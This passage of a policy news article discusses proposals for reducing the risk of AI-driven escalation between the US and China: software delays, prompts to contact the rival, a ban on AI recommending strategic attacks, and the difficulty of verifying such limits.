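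The military talks could produce something more practical, a memorandum about preventing accidents. The two armed forces were still working on it in early December, but disagreements within the US administration had slowed it down, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month.

### Delays, prompts and a ban on recommending attack

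Price and colleagues suggest changing the software as well as the rules, by adding automatic delays between escalatory steps. If one country makes its software wait ten minutes before each response, every exchange takes at least ten minutes, because the rival's software has nothing new to react to in between. In the illustrative spiral model, this delay would stretch about a minute of growth to more than an hour.

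One country could therefore slow the spiral alone, without a shared authority that could impose a pause, as a stock exchange can by halting trading. The delay would not make the responses smaller, so alert levels would still climb unless officials used the time. The country that waited would also be less prepared if the attack was real.

Prompting leaders to contact the other side would address the lack of evidence about its intentions. Price and colleagues doubt that a flashing banner telling leaders to pick up the phone would be enough. Suggesting a specific question would probably help more. In their story, for example, the American system could have suggested that leaders ask Beijing whether its satellites were moving because a US aircraft carrier had arrived.

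They also propose forbidding AI to recommend a strategic attack, even when a person makes the decision. This would have removed the American system's recommendation of a limited nuclear strike. However, the software could still list five options with estimated deaths and chances of success, and leaders would treat the option with the best score as a recommendation. The ban would not stop false warnings, which could still frighten leaders into choosing an attack themselves. It could also deprive a president of the more limited options that Ford hopes AI will find.

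### Limits that neither side can check

A required delay or human review would be harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which the superpowers could count from space during the Cold War. Satellites can't show whether a program waits ten minutes or whether an officer read the evidence before approving a strike, and engineers could remove the delay soon after an inspector left.

Price and colleagues suggest inspections and an AI version of the Open Skies treaty, which lets member countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but think nuclear arms control would have seemed equally unrealistic in the late 1940s. But software is harder to open to a rival than an airfield, because an inspector who learns how a decision-support system recognises an attack may also learn how to fool it.

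Both governments also want the speed these limits would take away. Price and colleagues themselves call it unthinkable for the United States to give up the lead in military AI. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited the strikes on Iran. A general who expects the other side to cheat would see even a ten-minute delay as a disadvantage.

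Some commitments are easier to check, because each side can tell whether the other answers a test call or gives notice of an exercise. Washington also doesn't need a promise from Beijing to require a second source for a report that a ship has been boarded. If the report is false, China gains no military advantage from the three hours American officials spend checking it.
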